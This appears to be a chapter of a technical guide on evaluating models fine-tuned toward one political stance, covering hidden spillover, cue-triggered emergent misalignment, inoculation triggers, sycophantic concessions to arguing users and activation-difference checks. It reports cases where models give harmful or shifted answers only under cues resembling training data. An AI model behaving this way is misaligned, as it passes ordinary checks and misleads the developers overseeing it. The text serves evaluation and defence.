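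Developers can compare candidate prompts before training. A good prompt should shift the original model's answers on off-target issues in the direction of the expected spillover, while changing its answer on the target issue as little as possible. Suppose the original model opposes a higher minimum wage in 20 percent of samples. A prompt that raises this to 30 percent leaves most of the stance for the model to learn in training, but one that raises it to 80 percent leaves little. Developers also need to know what kind of spillover to expect, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. The few-shot preview can help predict the spillover, but it would have missed the shift on criminal justice.

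A prompt can also bring out the unwanted trait after inoculation. Tan and colleagues still got broadly harmful answers from models inoculated against insecure code when they used a system prompt about writing code. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to show the unwanted behaviour on request. Their early experiments also suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. A model inoculated with a conservative prompt might therefore give its original answers on guns and abortion in an ordinary test, but give more right-wing answers when a user mentions being a conservative.

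## Checking the finished model

Other confinement methods besides inoculation can also leave a hidden shift, so a single test of off-target opinions isn't enough. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work. Each compares the trained model with the original under the same conditions. The developer should repeat them after any later fine-tuning, because it can undo the confinement.

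### Issues sealed before training

By the end of training, many of the off-target issues on the developer's list are no longer a fair test, because the developer has used them for replayed answers or penalty questions, or to choose between versions of the model. The developer should therefore set some issues aside before training and not use them until the model is finished. Ideally, a colleague who takes no part in the training picks these issues at random from a long list, such as the topics of Pew's surveys, and keeps the questions until then.

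Both the number of sealed issues and the number of questions on each matter. If training shifted the model's stance on one issue in ten, a random draw of 20 issues would miss every affected one about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and a draw of 30 about 4 percent. Once a developer has looked at the results and retrained, that set no longer provides an independent check, so it makes sense to seal two or three sets.

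Testing on sealed issues can't detect a shift on something that nobody listed. Graham and colleagues gave their models 40 prompts in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. A judge scored the answers from 0 (the model agrees) to 1 (it pushes back). The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, and the copy trained on right-leaning business answers scored 0.51, a drop that a test of left–right opinions would not have found.

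### Open questions and rare answers

An average lean score can hide a few very bad answers. Suppose the original model scores 0.55 on an issue. After training, 95 answers in 100 still score 0.55 and the other five score 0.05, near the far right of the scale. The average drops by only 0.025, to 0.525, which is well within a margin of 0.05. The developer should count extreme answers separately.

The table breaks down the extreme answers to Graham and colleagues' eight open questions. It gives percentages for three right-trained copies of GPT-4.1, with 20 samples per question. The original model gave no extreme answers.

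| Subject of the question | Academic economics | Economics in a chatbot tone | Business advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Black people | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| White people | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Asian people | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| Immigrants | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Transgender people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gay marriage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women in leadership | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 28 | 2 | 8 |

The rates behind the averages of 28 and 2 percent were uneven across questions. All the extreme answers from the chatbot-toned copy were to one question, and without it that copy would have given 0 extreme answers out of 140.

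Even zero extreme answers in 160 samples doesn't show that the model never gives one. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result still allows:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 160 samples, r is about 1.9 percent. To lower this limit to 0.1 percent, the developer needs about 3,000 samples with no extreme answers. For each question, the limit is 14 percent if none of its 20 samples is extreme. These limits apply only to the questions asked, so adding new questions is more useful than sampling the same eight more times.

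They also depend on the judge catching every extreme answer. Graham and colleagues read all the answers the judge flagged and largely agreed with it, but that can't reveal extreme answers the judge missed. A developer should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

Neutral questions may make a model look safer than it is. On the team's 85 prompts about extreme right-wing views, scored from 0 (safe) to 1 (extreme), the original model scored 0.09, the chatbot-toned copy 0.29 and the academic copy 0.28. On a matching set of left-wing prompts, the original scored 0.11 and the academic copy 0.31. Right-leaning training apparently made the academic copy more willing to go along with extreme requests from either side, so the developer should include leading prompts from both.

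### Questions that resemble the training data

Mixing other examples into the training data can reduce a trait overall, but it can also teach the model when to show it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed this with emergent misalignment in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient made up 20 percent of the set, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard test questions. But when the team changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of answers were harmful.

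The table shows this result and three others. Each cue resembles something in the training data.

| Training | Model | Cue in the test | Harmful answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary answers | GPT-4.1 | A Python template for the answer | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
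| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary answers | GPT-4o | A Python template for the answer | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Mention of preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training lowers the loss in two ways, by changing the model's general tendencies and by linking new behaviour to features of the examples, such as a code template. Ordinary answers counteract the general change, but they do little to weaken the link if they never contain the feature.

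The averages also didn't show all of this effect. After the 10,000 ordinary answers, most of the remaining harm came from two of the eight test questions. In the mixing experiment, the average rate under the cue rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. A small test could also miss rates this low. At a true rate of 0.41 percent, 160 samples would contain no harmful answer about half the time.

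Inoculation left similar links between prompts and unwanted behavior. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model later gave harmful answers under harmless prompts, such as one calling it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Telling the trained model never to do this could still bring out the unwanted persona.

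Nobody appears to have run this test on a model with a political stance confined to one issue. Graham and colleagues measured their mixed models with ordinary off-target questions, so the near-zero average shift in the right-trained mixed model doesn't show what it would write about policing if the question were worded like one from an economics exam. They noticed that the unmixed right-trained model engaged with race science when a prompt presented it academically, though it resisted conspiracy theories.

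A developer can write the cues from the training file. Each sealed question should appear in a plain version and in one that copies the length, vocabulary and format of the stance questions. If the developer used an inoculation prompt, the test should include that prompt, its opposite and some harmless prompts that share a few of its words. The original model must answer every version too, because the wording alone may change its answers.

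For example, suppose the original model scores 0.55 on plainly worded policing questions and 0.50 on academically worded ones, while the trained model scores 0.54 and 0.35. The shift is −0.01 for plain wording and −0.15 for academic wording, so training has moved the model 0.14 further right when the wording is academic. If only one question in ten is worded that way, the average shift is about −0.02 and looks harmless.

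This check can miss cues that the developer doesn't think of. Some triggers in the inoculation experiments shared little more than a few words with the original prompt, and they varied between training runs.

### Other languages

Spillover from English training probably reaches other languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained two models towards the left or right with English party manifestos. They then asked the models whether they agreed with statements from European voting guides in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The models' opinions moved by almost the same amount in all five languages.

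That experiment changed a general leaning and included nothing to hold other issues in place. It is still unknown whether English examples that protect the model's answers on gun laws also protect them in Spanish. The experiment's result also may not extend to more distant languages. *BiasLab* (2026) gives some reason to think it might, since ten models kept the same direction of preference on six workplace topics across twelve languages. But *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the language of the prompt changed some stances, and suggests that a model may rely more on the evidence and framings common in that language's texts. For instance, Turkish and Greek documents may support different sides in the dispute over Aegean islands.

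The developer should translate the sealed questions into the languages that users write in, have a native speaker check each translation, and record the original model's answers in each language. Errors from a poor translation, or from a judge that is weak in the language, can look like a shift in the model's stance. Averaging over languages would hide a failure in one of them. *BiasLab* had a similar problem in its results on age, where opposed wordings of the same question partly cancelled each other out.

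### Long conversations

A model may change its answer when a user argues with it. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, with a second language model playing the user in five-turn conversations. The simulated user was neutral, agreed with a claim or disagreed with it. The median assistant took whichever side the user was on in 50 percent of cases when the user asked directly for its opinion, and in 79 percent when the user argued that side without asking for an opinion.

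*PoliticsBench* (2026) found that models were much more stable in a four-stage role-play test. None of the eight models moved more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale, and the average move was 0.61 points. The difference may come from the arguments, because *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) also found that supplying an argument shifts a model's political stance, with or without a longer conversation.

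The useful measure after stance training is whether the model concedes to one side more easily than before. Suppose the original model concedes to 60 percent of users who argue for looser gun laws and 60 percent of those who argue for stricter ones, and after training the figures are 75 and 45 percent. The average is still 60 percent, and the model's first answers may not have changed, but it now agrees much more readily with users on the right.

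The same model should play the simulated user before and after training, because Nogueira and colleagues found that the user's skill at arguing mattered when the assistant already held an opinion. Some conversations should begin with the target issue and then turn to a sealed one. Conversations vary because the simulated user responds to each answer, so this check needs many repeats and still covers only a few lines of argument.

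### Tasks that end in a decision

A model may describe gun laws exactly as it did before training and still treat a gun-rights group differently when it ranks grant applications. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites Shen, Clark and Mitra, who found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment on emergent misalignment by MacDiarmid and others, in which safety training removed misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks.

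A developer can test the model's decisions with matched pairs. The developer writes two grant applications with the same budget, experience and quality of writing, one from a group that wants stricter gun laws and one from a group that wants looser ones. The model chooses which to fund, and the developer swaps the order of the applications half the time. The shift is the difference between the finished model's share of left-coded choices and the original model's.

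The rest of the task should not suggest a political identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models recommended different salaries depending on signs of the user's race and sex. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), GPT-4o played people with assigned backgrounds, and nearly all of its conservative characters refused to evacuate. A test that gives the model a conservative role would therefore measure its stereotype of conservatives more than its own stance.

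A developer can also check the model's stance without asking for its opinion, by having it write for other people. *Stance Drift* (2026) tested nine models on messages about 112 propositions, with five starting stances for each, and found that the models often changed the user's position. All nine strengthened a stance more often than they softened it. A developer could ask both the original and the trained model to polish letters for and against stricter gun laws. If the trained model makes the letters against stronger and the letters in favour weaker than the original model does, its stance has shifted.

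No set of tasks covers everything users will do. The developer should start with the decisions the model will actually make, and check each kind separately so that opposite shifts don't cancel out.

### Reading the model's activations

A developer with access to both sets of weights can also look for changes inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with narrow training, including models that had learned false facts and models with emergent misalignment. Their method has four steps:

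1. Run 10,000 unrelated web texts through the original and the trained model.
2. Subtract the original activations from the new ones at the middle layer, for each of the first five word fragments.
3. Average the differences over the texts.
4. Translate the average into related words, or add it to the trained model's activations and see what the model writes.

The average difference often pointed to the training subject, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words about cooking, and adding the difference made it answer an unrelated request with something like a recipe.

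The team gave these results to an automated investigator built on GPT-5, which identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models, with up to 50 exchanges, identified the purpose for 39 percent.

Minder and colleagues think the trace comes from overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model can lower its loss by keeping that subject active all the time. When they removed the trace, the trained models got worse at predicting their training data. Two of the three models tested this way also got better at predicting unrelated text.

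Mixing ordinary web text into the training data mostly removed the trace. One ordinary text for every ten training texts weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the investigator could no longer reliably name the subject. In Llama-3.2 1B, the trace disappeared with the smallest amount of web text, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

For a political stance, the developer already knows the subject and needs to find out whether the trace contains a general leaning. Words about wages and employers would fit a change confined to the issue, whereas words about patriotism or the names of conservative politicians would suggest a wider one. The developer could also measure how far the average difference points along the shared political direction used for steering, and compare this with the same measurement for a copy trained on balanced answers. Neither test has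 published results for single-issue stances.

Finding no trace would be weak evidence that the change stayed confined to the target issue. Graham and colleagues also mixed their data one to one, and their left-trained model still shifted in all ten off-target categories. The models and data differ, so the comparison is loose, but mixing at that ratio may hide the trace without stopping the spillover. A shift that appears only with a cue may also leave no trace on random web text, so the developer should repeat the comparison on text written in the style of the training data. A difference in activations doesn't show what the model will write, so this check is best used to choose further questions.

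### Answers that should have changed

A model can also fail by changing too little. For example, its answers may match the claim about labour costs but still contradict the claim that sick pay leads to job losses. Replayed answers, penalties and frozen neurons all make this failure more likely, because they keep other answers from changing.

The simplest check is to score the linked questions against the changes the developer listed before training. That shows whether each answer moved, but not whether the answers are consistent with each other. The developer should also ask the model about the claim on labour costs, the premise about sick pay and the conclusion in one conversation, and count how often it accepts the first two but denies the third.

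If the model accepts the claim in 90 percent of conversations and the premise in 80 percent, it accepts both in at least 70 percent. If it accepts the conclusion in only 40 percent, at least 30 percent of conversations contain a contradiction.

Asking the three questions together may prompt the model to reason more carefully than usual, so the developer should also ask them separately. The questions should include cases that were not in the training file, such as compulsory pension contributions. A model that gets sick pay right but pensions wrong has probably memorised an answer without learning the connection.

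### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model to oppose a higher minimum wage. Before training, the developer set two limits for each check, a release margin and a wider outer limit. A result within the release margin needs no further action. A result between the two limits is acceptable only if the developer discloses it. The developer also allowed only one round of retraining, because repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad model will pass by chance. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a bad model, three independent attempts have about a 14 percent chance of producing at least one wrong pass.

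All the figures below are invented. Negative shifts are to the right, brackets show 90 percent intervals, and the results for sealed issues cover only the issue that moved most.

| Check | Release margin | Outer limit | First model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target stance, new questions | −0.20 or further right | −0.10 or further right | −0.27 (−0.30 to −0.24) | −0.25 (−0.28 to −0.22) |
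| Sealed issues, plain questions | ±0.05 | ±0.10 | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.00) | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) |
| Extreme answers, upper limit | 0.5% | 1% | 0.3% (none in 1,000) | 0.3% (none in 1,000) |
| Sealed issues, training style | ±0.05 | ±0.10 | −0.13 (−0.16 to −0.10) | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.00) |
| Sealed issues, Spanish | ±0.05 | ±0.10 | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.02) | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.00) |
| Change in extra concessions to right-leaning users | ±10 points | ±20 points | +6 (+3 to +9) | +4 (+1 to +7) |
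| Left-coded choices in paired decisions | ±5 points | ±10 points | −6 (−11 to −1) | −6 (−8 to −4) |
| Contradictions on linked questions | 5% | 10% | 24% (20 to 28) | 3% (2 to 4) |

The first model moves well to the right when questions resemble the training data, and it contradicts itself in about a quarter of conversations about sick pay. Judged on plain questions alone, it looks ready for release, because it has learned the stance, its largest shift on the sealed questions is small, and it gave no extreme answers.

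The training file probably caused both failures. The stance questions were long and academic, while all the replayed answers followed short, casual questions, so the model could tell from the style which politics to apply. The file also included the original answer on sick pay. The developer rewrites half of each group of questions in the other style, replaces the sick-pay answer with the one the new stance requires, and trains again from the original model. The paired decisions were inconclusive, so the developer also writes more of them. The developer then tests the new model on the second set of sealed issues.

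The retrained model passes every check except the paired decisions. With more tasks, the interval for that check is narrow enough to show that the shift is real. The whole interval lies within the outer limit, but part of it is beyond the release margin. The developer can still release the model under the rules set beforehand, with a notice that it chooses left-coded applicants about six percentage points less often than the original and that nobody should use it to rank political organisations.

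A charity that wanted the model to rank such applications should instead return to the original model, because six changed decisions in every hundred would affect the work it needs the model for, and a notice wouldn't help the applicants. If it still wants the new stance, it should add it by prompt only to questions about the minimum wage. Any developer should also return to the original model if the retrained model's interval extends past an outer limit, or if the target stance disappears once the other answers stay the same.
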